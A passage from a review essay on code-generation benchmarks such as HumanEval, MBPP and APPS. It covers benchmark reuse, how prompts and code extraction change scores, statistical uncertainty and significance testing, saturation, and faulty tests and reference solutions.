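Comparison with earlier work also helps explain why APPS and MBPP often appear in the same studies. In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes programs, and the training software runs them against unit tests and rewards the model when they pass. This requires many problems with tests. APPS has 5,000 training problems, while MBPP has only 374 and HumanEval has none. Several research teams have therefore trained on APPS and used MBPP to check whether the improvement carries over to problems from another source.

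An early example is *CodeRL* (2022). After training on APPS, the CodeRL model solved 63.0% of MBPP problems within 80 attempts, without further training. The previous best published score was 61.4%, from Google's fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model. The test was not completely independent of the training data, since 12.6% of MBPP's programs had more than half of their lines in the APPS training set, but more than half of the programs shared no lines with it.

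The next year, *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated this design with a method called PPOCoder and reported 68.2% on MBPP, compared with CodeRL's 63.0%. *RLTF* (2023) also trained on APPS and tested on MBPP without further training, and said this was the same setting as CodeRL's.

The 2026 curriculum-learning paper trains on 80% of APPS+ and uses the other 20% to monitor training. It gives three reasons. APPS+ has 7,456 problems, more than the paper's other five benchmarks combined. Training on it alone keeps those five unseen until the final test. Its difficulty labels, which were written by people, could also be compared with labels based on how often a model solves each problem.

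These reasons are more specific than the paper's reasons for choosing its test benchmarks. They also explain how APPS can remain useful even though relatively few studies report scores on it.

### From one results table to the next

A results table can influence which benchmark the next study uses, as happened with MBPP. Google's MBPP score gave the CodeRL team a result to beat, and CodeRL's score then became the natural target for PPOCoder. Each new result made MBPP more useful to the next team. A team that chose a different benchmark would have had to run the earlier methods on it or give up the comparison.

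The same process can begin with a laboratory's report and continue in academic work. OpenAI's Codex scores are the first two entries in the phi-1 table. Van der Vleuten's thesis uses that table to introduce the best models of 2023, even though its own experiments are on MBPP and APPS.

Koch and colleagues propose that successful benchmarks and the institutions behind them keep gaining prominence, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect. Parts of this pattern are well documented for code benchmarks, because authors name the studies whose setups they copied. Its overall strength is unknown. Measuring it would require testing whether benchmarks with more published scores attract more new studies than equally good and convenient benchmarks with fewer.

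### Reviewers, search and Python

Reviewers could reinforce the loop by asking for results on familiar benchmarks. Ott and colleagues say that record scores still heavily influence which papers get accepted, and Koch and colleagues cite the need for such scores as a barrier to new ideas. Neither team examined reviews or acceptance decisions, so this explanation is also an inference.

A small interview study offers some indirect support. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer scientists, five of them doctoral students, how they used language-model leaderboards. The three who worked on natural language processing were under pressure to compare their work with the best existing results. The four who worked on human–computer interaction or on systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

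Most of the interviewees distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Researchers could likewise know about the flaws of a benchmark such as HumanEval and continue to report scores on it. The interviews were not about code benchmarks, though, and eight people recruited mainly through one Canadian university cannot represent the whole field.

Koohestani and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that there are so many benchmarks that suitable ones are hard to find, so many researchers fall back on HumanEval. They built a search tool called BenchScout to address this, and 22 participants rated its effectiveness at 4.0 out of 5. These ratings suggest that people welcome help with the search, but they don't show that users would choose different benchmarks or that difficulty in searching caused their earlier choices.

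Some researchers know the alternatives and still prefer the established option. Liu and colleagues considered several other training frameworks before settling on SafeCoder. They rejected one partly because it had no published baselines for robustness, a problem that a better search tool would not have solved.

A preference for Python is another plausible reason researchers choose these benchmarks, but its effect is unmeasured. Gao and colleagues argue that most research on code generation comes from the AI community, which prefers Python, and that the existing Python benchmarks encourage more Python studies. They call this a "Python-centric research cycle".

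Other evidence fits their account. Every code repository that Chu and colleagues collected was mainly in Python. Of the training examples that Liu and colleagues used, 56% were in Python, 15% in Java and 2% in C++. A Python benchmark therefore suits both the researchers' tools and the models' training. This could explain why the leading benchmarks use Python, but not why HumanEval leads, since most of its competitors test Python too.

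### The case for shared benchmarks

Reusing a benchmark has scientific advantages. If two teams test their methods on the same problems in the same way, readers can compare the results directly. Replication is also easier, because other researchers can download the problems and tests instead of rebuilding them. Koch and colleagues add that shared benchmarks help less wealthy institutions take part, since someone else has already paid to create the data.

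Some concentration can improve a benchmark. Koch and colleagues argue that a field needs to study a benchmark closely to establish whether it is valid. Ott and colleagues suggest that fewer, carefully checked benchmarks covering several abilities might be better than many that hardly anyone uses.

Shared benchmarks also make it harder for authors to pick a test that favours their method. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and each benchmark has an independent 50% chance of favouring it. If authors can try five benchmarks and report only the best result, the chance that at least one favours their method is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If readers expect a particular benchmark, authors cannot drop it without attracting attention.

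The curriculum-learning paper illustrates the benefit. According to its introduction, the new method beats all five competing methods in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, but the full results show 19 wins, one tie and five losses. All five losses are on HumanEval, MBPP or the extended HumanEval. The method wins with every model on LiveCodeBench, so reporting only that benchmark would have hidden the losses.

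This protection is incomplete because authors still make choices within a benchmark. For example, they can use 427 MBPP problems or 378, and they can change the prompt or the number of attempts. A familiar benchmark can also be wrong for the question. Koch and colleagues warn that researchers may gain credibility from a widely recognised dataset even when a more specialised one is technically more appropriate.

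## Comparing scores across studies

Researchers reuse benchmarks mainly so that readers can compare results from different papers, but HumanEval and MBPP scores are less comparable than they appear. Studies differ in which problems they use, how they prompt the model and how they extract its code, and these choices can change a model's score by more than the gap between competing models. HumanEval is also so small that chance could explain many published differences. Comparisons are safer within a single study, where one team runs every model in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from academic papers, although two of the statistical analyses come from researchers at Meta and Anthropic.

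### One name, several sets of problems

An "MBPP score" can refer to at least five sets of problems. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) used the 500 problems in the original test portion. Liu and colleagues used 427, probably the hand-edited subset, though Austin and colleagues counted 426 problems in it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) and *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) used only the 257 test problems from the edited subset. Others use the 378 problems that EvalPlus kept in its extended version of MBPP.

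| Set | Problems | Example of use | Standard error at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, complete | 164 | Fetanat | 2.3 points |
| HumanEval, reduced | 161 | Liu and colleagues | 2.4 |
| MBPP, complete | 974 | – | 1.0 |
| MBPP, original test portion | 500 | Xue and colleagues | 1.3 |
| MBPP, edited subset | 427 | Liu and colleagues | 1.5 |
| MBPP, EvalPlus subset | 378 | The 2026 curriculum-learning paper | 1.5 |
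| MBPP, test part of the edited subset | 257 | Sepidband and colleagues | 1.9 |

Studies can even misreport the number of problems in a benchmark. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) gives MBPP 1,401 problems instead of 974, probably by adding the edited subset of 427 to the full set, which already contains it.

Leaving three problems out of HumanEval makes little difference to a model's score. A model that solves 148 of the 164 problems scores 90.2%. On 161 problems, it would score between 90.1% and 91.9%, depending on which three are missing.

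MBPP scores depend on which set of problems a study uses. Xue and colleagues scored 21 models and saved versions of models on both the 500-problem set and MBPP+, which has 378 problems and harder tests. All 21 scored 2 to 11 points higher on MBPP+, even though harder tests should lower scores. The 378 problems are probably easier or more clearly worded, but MBPP+ also changes the prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

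### Prompts

MBPP's tests call each function by name, so a correct program with a different function name fails. The standard prompt reveals the name because it includes the three tests. Fetanat first used prompts without the name, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved 32 of the 257 problems within 128 attempts, a pass@128 score of 12.5%. Supplying the names in a separate run raised the same model's total to 204 problems, or 79.4%.

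HumanEval avoids this problem because its prompts always include the function header. *PanGu-Coder* (2022) reports that adding the tests to the prompt raised MBPP scores substantially but not HumanEval scores. Two studies could therefore report similar HumanEval scores but different MBPP scores because only one of them included the tests in its prompts.

The rest of the prompt wording also varies. Sepidband and colleagues simply ask the model to complete the Python function. The prompt in *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) describes the model as "an exceptionally intelligent coding assistant", then gives several instructions about the answer's format.

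Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured how much such differences matter. They gave five OpenAI models 27 versions of each prompt in HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval. The versions combined three output formats (plain code, JSON and XML), three personas and three levels of urgency. The most urgent versions described a production outage that put someone's job at risk.

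| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest of 27 scores | Highest of 27 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

With the plain prompt, o3-mini comes last, but its best score is the highest of all. GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4o-mini by 15.8 points with the same prompt, yet GPT-4.1's worst score equals GPT-4o-mini's best. The extremes of 27 scores exaggerate the typical effect, since chance alone would produce some spread. The extremes matter, though, when researchers choose a prompt after seeing the results. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024), for example, reports each model's score with whichever prompt format suited it best. Scores chosen this way tend to be higher than those from a study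 that fixed one prompt in advance.

### Extracting and scoring the code

Models often surround their code with explanations or formatting, which the evaluation harness has to remove. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports that the raw output of a model called Dream 7B scored about 8% below its published result on HumanEval. The model sometimes put its code inside a formatted block, and the scoring script counted those answers as failures. Extracting the code from the blocks reduced the gap to less than 2%.

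Extraction may also explain part of o3-mini's low score with the plain prompt. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's hidden reasoning, but they used a different extraction method for each output format. They also report that JSON answers had pass rates near zero unless the software corrected how line breaks were encoded.

Some errors affect only particular problems. The prompt for HumanEval's problem 50 includes a helper function, and *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) found that an extractor sometimes dropped this function when isolating the model's answer. A correct program that calls the helper would then fail.

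*CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests translation between programming languages, found that a more flexible extractor helped some models more than others. Changing the extractor can therefore change how models rank as well as the overall level of their scores.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts and the scoring rule. *MultiPL-E*, a 2022 project that translated the benchmarks into other programming languages, obtained 15.5% on MBPP for the model InCoder, whose own paper reported 19.4%. *MultiPL-E* generated 200 programs per problem instead of one and added function headers to the prompts. It suggests that using one program inflated the original score. However, a single random sample makes pass@1 noisier without raising it on average, so the prompt or the sampling settings may be a better explanation.

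Some studies replace the tests with a language model that reads the code and judges whether it is correct. Fetanat compared the two approaches on the same answers to HumanEval and MBPP problems. With 128 attempts per problem, one model scored 96.4% according to the judge and 28.3% according to the tests. The missing function names explain part of the gap, but 67% of this model's answers were not valid Python. In an earlier run of what should have been the same model, only 0.4% were invalid. Fetanat could not establish why the second run went wrong, partly because records of the original set-up were incomplete.

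### Re-scoring published results

Xue and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether published scores are comparable. They study diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order rather than strictly left to right. Before comparing their own models with four others, they re-scored those four with a single harness. Across 18 results, the new scores differed from the published ones by a median of about two points.

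Six of the 18 results concern general knowledge or mathematics. For the 12 coding results, the median difference is about three points, and ten of the re-scored figures were lower than the published ones, two of them by more than 13 points. Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to 44.5% on HumanEval, and a related model, Dream-Coder-7B, fell from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP. Dream-Coder-7B's developers had used the 378-problem set with no worked examples in the prompt, while Xue and colleagues used 500 problems and three examples.

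These differences change the comparison between the two models:

| Dream-Coder-7B's lead over Dream-7B | Published scores | Re-scored |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8.6 points | 21.3 points |
| MBPP | 19.7 points | 7.0 points |

Dream-Coder-7B is ahead in both the published scores and the uniform test, so the published ranking is correct. Its advantage is mainly on HumanEval in the uniform test, but a reader who relied on the published scores would conclude that it is mainly on MBPP.

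Even when a comparison uses the same harness for every model, the fixed set-up may suit some models better than others. When Xue and colleagues changed only the format of the MBPP prompt, scores changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points, and smaller models generally gained more. The ranking stayed broadly the same.

Scores for new methods are also hard to compare because the methods differ in how many times they call the model. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure, and found that few gave competing methods equal computing budgets. Kadam then ran 66 of the techniques on one model, and 51 did better on the quality they targeted than a single answer from the model. Only one clearly beat simply generating several programs and picking one with an automatic ranking, and 22 did clearly worse. These techniques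 were not mainly meant to make code pass more tests, but the same problem arises whenever a paper compares a method that makes many attempts with a published pass@1 score.

### Sampling error

Suppose two studies use exactly the same set-up. Their scores are still uncertain if we treat the problems as a random sample from a larger pool, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. For a score p on n problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error is:

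```
SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

   = √( 0.9 × 0.1 / 164 ) ≈ 0.023
```

At 90% on HumanEval the standard error is therefore about 2.3 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.6 points either way.

The standard error formula based on the central limit theorem performs poorly on small benchmarks and near the maximum score. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also wrongly gives a perfect score an error of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 97.7% to 100% for a perfect HumanEval score of 164 out of 164, and from 84.7% to 93.9% for 148 out of 164.

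A small team wrote HumanEval's problems by hand, so they are not really a random sample, and the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty due to the choice of problems. Someone who only wants to know how a model does on these 164 exercises can ignore that uncertainty, but most researchers use the score as evidence of more general programming ability.

A second source of error is that the model may answer the same problem differently next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources and uses HumanEval as an example. For models that solve about half the problems, the difference needed for significance at the 5% level is:

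- 11 points, if a researcher compares two overall scores from one attempt per problem
- 8 points, if the researcher compares the models problem by problem
- 2 to 4 points, if the researcher also averages over many attempts at each problem

At 90%, the first figure falls to about 6.5 points and the second to about 4.6. Wang, who works at Meta, points out that the company's Llama 3 report gives intervals of about 7 points either way on HumanEval. By that method, a lead would need to be about 10 points to count as significant, and many of the report's comparisons show smaller gaps.

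Averaging over several attempts per problem reduces the variance of a score, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of problems. In an example where the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that four attempts per problem halve the variance, and that no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it.

Many studies instead lower the model's temperature to make its output less random. Jadhav and colleagues set it to 0 for most of their models, and Sepidband and colleagues used 0.2. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise. A model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly would always be right at temperature 0, and one with a 40% chance would always be wrong. Attempts at the same question no longer vary, but the differences between questions grow, and repeated attempts can't average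 them away.

### A paired comparison

Suppose one model solves 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems (90.2%) and another solves 152 (92.7%). Each model makes one attempt per problem, with these results:

| | Second model solves | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model solves | 142 | 6 |
| First model fails | 10 | 6 |

The 148 problems on which the models agree (142 solved by both and 6 by neither) say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 16. If the models were equally good, each of these 16 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6, in either direction, is:

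```
p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + ... + C(16,6)] / 2^16

  = 2 × 14,893 / 65,536 ≈ 0.45
```

Equally good models would produce a gap this large nearly half the time. When two models disagree on 16 problems, the split must be at least 13 to 3, a lead of 6.1 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

Jadhav and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 79.3% on HumanEval+ when the prompt asked for JSON and 73.2% when it also included an expert persona and moderate urgency. Their figures imply that the model solved 18 problems only with the first prompt and 8 only with the second, which gives p = 0.076. A larger gap between two other prompts, 82.9% against 73.2%, gives p = 0.004. But they chose those two prompts after seeing the scores, taking the best with one constraint and the worst with three, so this p-value overstates the evidence.

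A paired test needs the result for each problem, and most papers publish only the overall percentage. Readers who compare scores from two papers therefore have to use the weaker unpaired test, even if both papers used the same 164 problems. Many papers also don't report any uncertainty. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these tests, the literature has largely treated scores as exact measurements. Kadam likewise found that few of the 628 reviewed studies reported variance.

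### Current scores and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. HumanEval is saturated, since Koohestani and colleagues found that recent models score close to 100%. By October 2026, Kadam considered both HumanEval and MBPP saturated, and described even the versions with more tests as "legacy anchors", useful only for comparison with earlier work.

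Smaller models still have plenty of room to improve. *More Than a Score* (2025) reports HumanEval scores from 30.5% to 86.6% for eight open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Xue and colleagues' results from September 2026 include these models:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.9% | 55.0% |
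| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59.8% | 68.4% |

The benchmarks can still show large differences between small models, as long as one team tests all the models in the same way. The benchmarks are much less useful for comparing the best models.

With one attempt per problem, a lead of five problems can never be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test. Even if the leading model solves every problem the other solves, plus five more, p = 0.0625. A model that solves 159 of HumanEval's 164 problems (97.0%) leaves only five unsolved, so even a perfect score from a later model would not be significantly better. More attempts per problem would reduce the noise, but some of the remaining failures may come from faulty tests.

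Set-up choices also matter more when scores are near the maximum. GPT-4.1's score on HumanEval+ varied by 6.1 points across the 27 prompts. If two leading models both score above 95%, the effect of using different prompts could easily be larger than any real difference between them.

A model that already solves 156 of HumanEval's 164 problems can gain at most eight from a new technique but could lose many more. Kadam found such losses when testing ten techniques on four models. For the two models that scored highest without any technique, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed the share of correct programs by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, because the models already scored near the maximum and had probably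 seen its problems in training.

Sepidband and colleagues tested their method on HumanEval and MBPP. Because scores there were high, they then moved to BigCodeBench, which left more room for improvement, and combined the method with a coding agent.

### Many studies on one benchmark

Studies that test a type of method on HumanEval all use the same 164 problems. If those problems happen to suit the method, the improvements reported in 20 such studies will all be too high, and adding more HumanEval studies will not correct the error.

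A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each study tests the method on one benchmark, and the gain it observes is the sum of three parts: the method's true average gain, an effect of the benchmark and an effect of the study. The benchmark effect has variance T and is the same for every study that uses that benchmark. The study effect has variance S and is independent for each study. If N studies are spread evenly over B benchmarks, averaging gives:

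```
variance of the average gain = T/B + S/N
```

Adding studies reduces only the second term. The numbers below are hypothetical and assume a standard deviation of 5 points between benchmarks and 3 points between studies, so T is 25 and S is 9.

| Studies | Benchmarks | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.3 |

Under these assumptions, two studies on different benchmarks give a more precise estimate of the method's general benefit than 200 studies on the same one. The error is also hard to notice, because the benchmark effect is the same in every study on a given benchmark and so doesn't add to the spread among them. A reviewer who looked only at the spread among 20 HumanEval studies would calculate a standard error of 3/√20, or about 0.7 points.

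This argument depends on T being large enough to matter, and some evidence suggests it is. The curriculum-learning method won every comparison on LiveCodeBench but lost several on HumanEval and MBPP. Similarly, in Xue and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-9B leads Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 9 points on HumanEval and trails it by 13 on MBPP. Prompt format could explain part of that reversal, but the reversal is larger than any format effect they measured.

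Benchmarks can also be too similar to count as independent. HumanEval and MBPP are so alike that a method suited to one may well suit the other. If r is the correlation between benchmark effects, the first term becomes T × (1 + (B − 1) × r) / B. For 20 studies spread over two unrelated benchmarks, the illustrative standard error would be 3.6 points. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be 4.8 points, hardly better than with one benchmark.

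The same formula applies to related problems within a benchmark. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect using computer-generated school mathematics problems, made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. When a test of 100 problems drew on 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between tests. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, because problems from the same template were usually either all easy or all hard for the model.

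The penalty was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. Tasks from the same repository had much less in common than problems from the same template. Similarly, how much a field loses by concentrating on HumanEval depends on how much a method's benefit varies between benchmarks. Measuring that variation requires testing the same methods on several benchmarks.

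## Faulty tests and reference solutions

Some incorrect programs pass the tests in HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, and about one in nine of HumanEval's reference solutions was faulty. Stricter tests lower almost every model's score, but rankings change mainly among models that already had similar scores. Most of this evidence comes from academic groups, although the best-known estimates of false positives come from DeepMind, a company laboratory.

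### A wrong program that passes

HumanEval's problem 58 requires a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) show an answer from ChatGPT that finds the shared elements, sorts them, and then converts the sorted list to a set. Python sets are unordered, so the last step can undo the sorting.

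| Input lists | Right answer | ChatGPT's program |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 and 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first two rows are HumanEval tests, and the program passes them by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and puts each whole number in the slot that matches its remainder when divided by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1. None of HumanEval's tests for this problem exposes the mistake.

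Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports that a manual check of programs from six models found 19 that passed HumanEval's tests but were wrong. One was a GPT-3.5 program for converting numbers to another base, which failed when the number was 0. For *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), researchers broke the reference solutions by replacing an operator with its opposite. On five problems, the broken program still passed every test.

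### A right program that fails

Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. In April, June, September and November, the reference solution should reject any day below 1 or above 30. Its condition for doing so has this form:

```
(month has 30 days) and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore wrongly returns False for 31 December 1999. Brackets around the two checks on the day would fix it.

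HumanEval's original tests include no date that exposes this error, so a correct program still passes. It would fail if someone added a test for 31 December and took the expected answer from the reference solution. Koohestani and colleagues report that variants of HumanEval with extra tests took their expected answers from faulty reference solutions.

Task 47 has a mistake in its description. It asks for the median of a list and gives 15 as the answer for −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20. In order, these numbers are −10, 4, 6, 10, 20, 1000. The middle two are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. (ChatGPT-3.5 has repeated the wrong answer, a possible sign that it saw the problem in training.)

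The hidden test for the same list expects 8, so a correct program passes. But some methods run several candidate programs on the examples in the description and discard those that fail, which on task 47 would eliminate every correct program.

Vague descriptions can also cause wrong rejections. If a description does not say how to handle negative numbers or invalid input, a model may make a reasonable choice that differs from the reference solution's.

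### EvalPlus

Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus to add tests to existing benchmarks automatically. For HumanEval, it works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and suggests difficult new inputs. Three different prompts produce about 30 of these per problem.
2. The software makes small changes to these inputs while keeping their type. It might add 1 to a number, repeat part of a string or remove an item from a list. This continues until there are 1,000 more inputs or an hour has passed.
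3. Inputs that break a problem's rules are removed. The researchers wrote these rules by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.
4. The software runs the model's program and the reference solution on each input and compares their outputs.

The last step needs correct reference solutions, so Liu, Xia and colleagues rewrote all 164. They compared the new versions with the originals and found that 18 originals (11%) were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five did not handle unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

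The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, 80 times as many as the original. (The original's average is taken as 9.6, higher than OpenAI's figure of 7.7, because it includes more than 100 random checks in each of four problems.) Most of the new tests are redundant. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced version with 16 tests per problem, close to its 76.2% on the full set.

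The EvalPlus team later built MBPP+ from the hand-edited subset of MBPP, keeping 399 problems and correcting wrong reference solutions. According to EvalPlus's release notes, the average number of tests per problem rose from 3.1 to 108.5. The team has since removed another 21 broken problems, leaving 378.

Liu, Xia and colleagues scored 26 models on HumanEval and HumanEval+. The table shows some of their results with one attempt per problem at temperature 0:

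| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34 billion) | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |
| CodeGen (16 billion) | 32.9% | 26.8% | 6.1 | 19% |
| InCoder (6.7 billion) | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% |
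| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 14.6% | 12.8% | 1.8 | 12% |

The paper's abstract gives the fall in pass@k as up to 19.3–28.9%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. The largest fall is 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100.

Weaker models lost more points when they were allowed more attempts. StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters, lost 4.4 points on pass@1 and 8.8 on pass@100. ChatGPT lost 6.9 points on pass@1 but 2.9 on pass@100.

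A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model can never solve a certain problem, but each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. The expected credit for that problem is:

```
pass@1   = 0.02
pass@100 = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87
```

A stronger model will usually also write a right program within 100 attempts, so the false positive no longer affects its score.

Liu, Xia and colleagues also found that some models changed rank. WizardCoder and Phind both beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+, although WizardCoder had only tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval and Phind had trailed it. SantaCoder also overtook InCoder. These changes are small. For example, WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by only two problems on HumanEval+.

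The change for WizardCoder also disappears in the paper's other results, which average over many random attempts. WizardCoder trails ChatGPT by about eight points on both benchmarks in those results, and Phind leads on both. This comparison is imperfect too, because ChatGPT ran at only one temperature, while the other two models' scores come from the best of four. Still, the paper's results are only weak evidence that better tests changed the order of these three models.

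### HumanEvalNext

Koohestani and colleagues revised every HumanEval problem by hand. Their version, HumanEvalNext, corrects reference solutions, clarifies descriptions and adds type annotations, which state what kind of data a function accepts and returns. It averages 16 tests per problem, twice as many as the original, and more of them cover cases such as zero, negative numbers and empty inputs. The number of problems with fewer than five tests fell from 34 to 2.

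The revision took more than 100 hours, and an independent reviewer spent another 16 hours checking it. Koohestani and colleagues then tested ten open models chosen from the top of public leaderboards:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable-code-3b | 30.7% | 25.6% | 1.8% |
| CodeLlama-13b-Instruct | 50.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% |
| codegemma-7b-it | 60.4% | 51.8% | 41.5% |
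| starchat2-15b | 73.8% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| Artigenz-Coder-6.7B | 75.6% | 72.6% | 53.7% |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 76.8% | 71.3% | 53.7% |
| starcoder2-15b-instruct | 77.4% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct | 80.2% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 87.2% | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| Nxcode-CQ-7B | 87.2% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| Average | 70.0% | 58.7% | 38.8% |

The abstract reports that average pass@1 was 31.2% lower than on HumanEval and 19.9% lower than on HumanEval+. These figures are percentage points, and the relative drops were 45% and 34%.

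CodeQwen1.5's score fell by 76 points, which has a large effect on the first average. Without it, the average fall from HumanEval is 26 points. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that leaked test problems may have inflated some of the original scores. But they list CodeQwen's base version, not its chat version, so a poor fit with the instruction-style prompt or a mix-up between versions could also explain the fall.

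Differences in set-up may have affected other models' scores too. Three of the HumanEval scores, including stable-code's 30.72%, do not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 164, but all the HumanEvalNext scores do. The HumanEval scores may therefore come from a different procedure, such as averaging several attempts.

These results don't show how much of the fall is due to repairs, because Koohestani and colleagues also deliberately made the benchmark harder, partly by changing problems, and did not measure that effect separately. HumanEval+ gives a rough guide, since it mostly keeps the original tasks but has corrected solutions and far more tests. The move to HumanEval+ accounts for 11.3 of the 31.2 points. The other 19.9 come from a mix of harder problems, further repairs, different prompts and perhaps less benefit from memorised answers.

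Added difficulty probably explains much of the 19.9-point difference, although tests aimed at particular edge cases may also catch mistakes that HumanEval+ misses. The number of tests cannot explain the difference, because HumanEvalNext has far fewer tests than HumanEval+.

A lower score doesn't prove that a benchmark is better, as a second version of HumanEvalNext shows. Koohestani and colleagues had an AI agent revise the problems, at a cost of $5.28. Two reviewers slightly preferred its work overall, but the average score was 21.6%, 17 points lower than on the version revised by hand. Some of the agent's reference solutions relied on unintended assumptions, which could cause correct programs to fail.

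### Three visible tests in MBPP

MBPP's three tests per problem are simple and miss many mistakes. When Koohestani and colleagues revised 100 MBPP problems and raised the average number of tests to about 12, the average score of the same ten models fell from 53.8% to 40.4%. They also changed the descriptions and solutions, as they did for HumanEvalNext, so the extra tests may not explain the whole fall.

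MBPP's standard prompt includes the three tests used for scoring, so a system can also run many programs on them and submit one that passes. Any wrong program chosen this way is scored as correct, though some would fail if the benchmark used hidden tests.

This can make a method look much better than a single answer from the same model. A system that filtered 80 programs per problem from Google's 2021 model in this way would submit only one answer per problem but score 59.6%, compared with 15–17% for a single attempt. *MultiPL-E* avoids this by removing the tests from the prompts and using them as hidden tests.

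### False positives in APPS

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which presents DeepMind's system for programming contests, estimates how common false positives are. For each dataset, the researchers took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | False positives |
|---|---|---|
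| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, before added tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, after added tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% |

With only 50 programs per dataset, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval is 46–72% for APPS and 19–44% for HumanEval. APPS does worse despite having more tests, possibly because its problems are more complex. The researchers also note that some problems have far fewer tests than average, and that several tests may check much the same thing.

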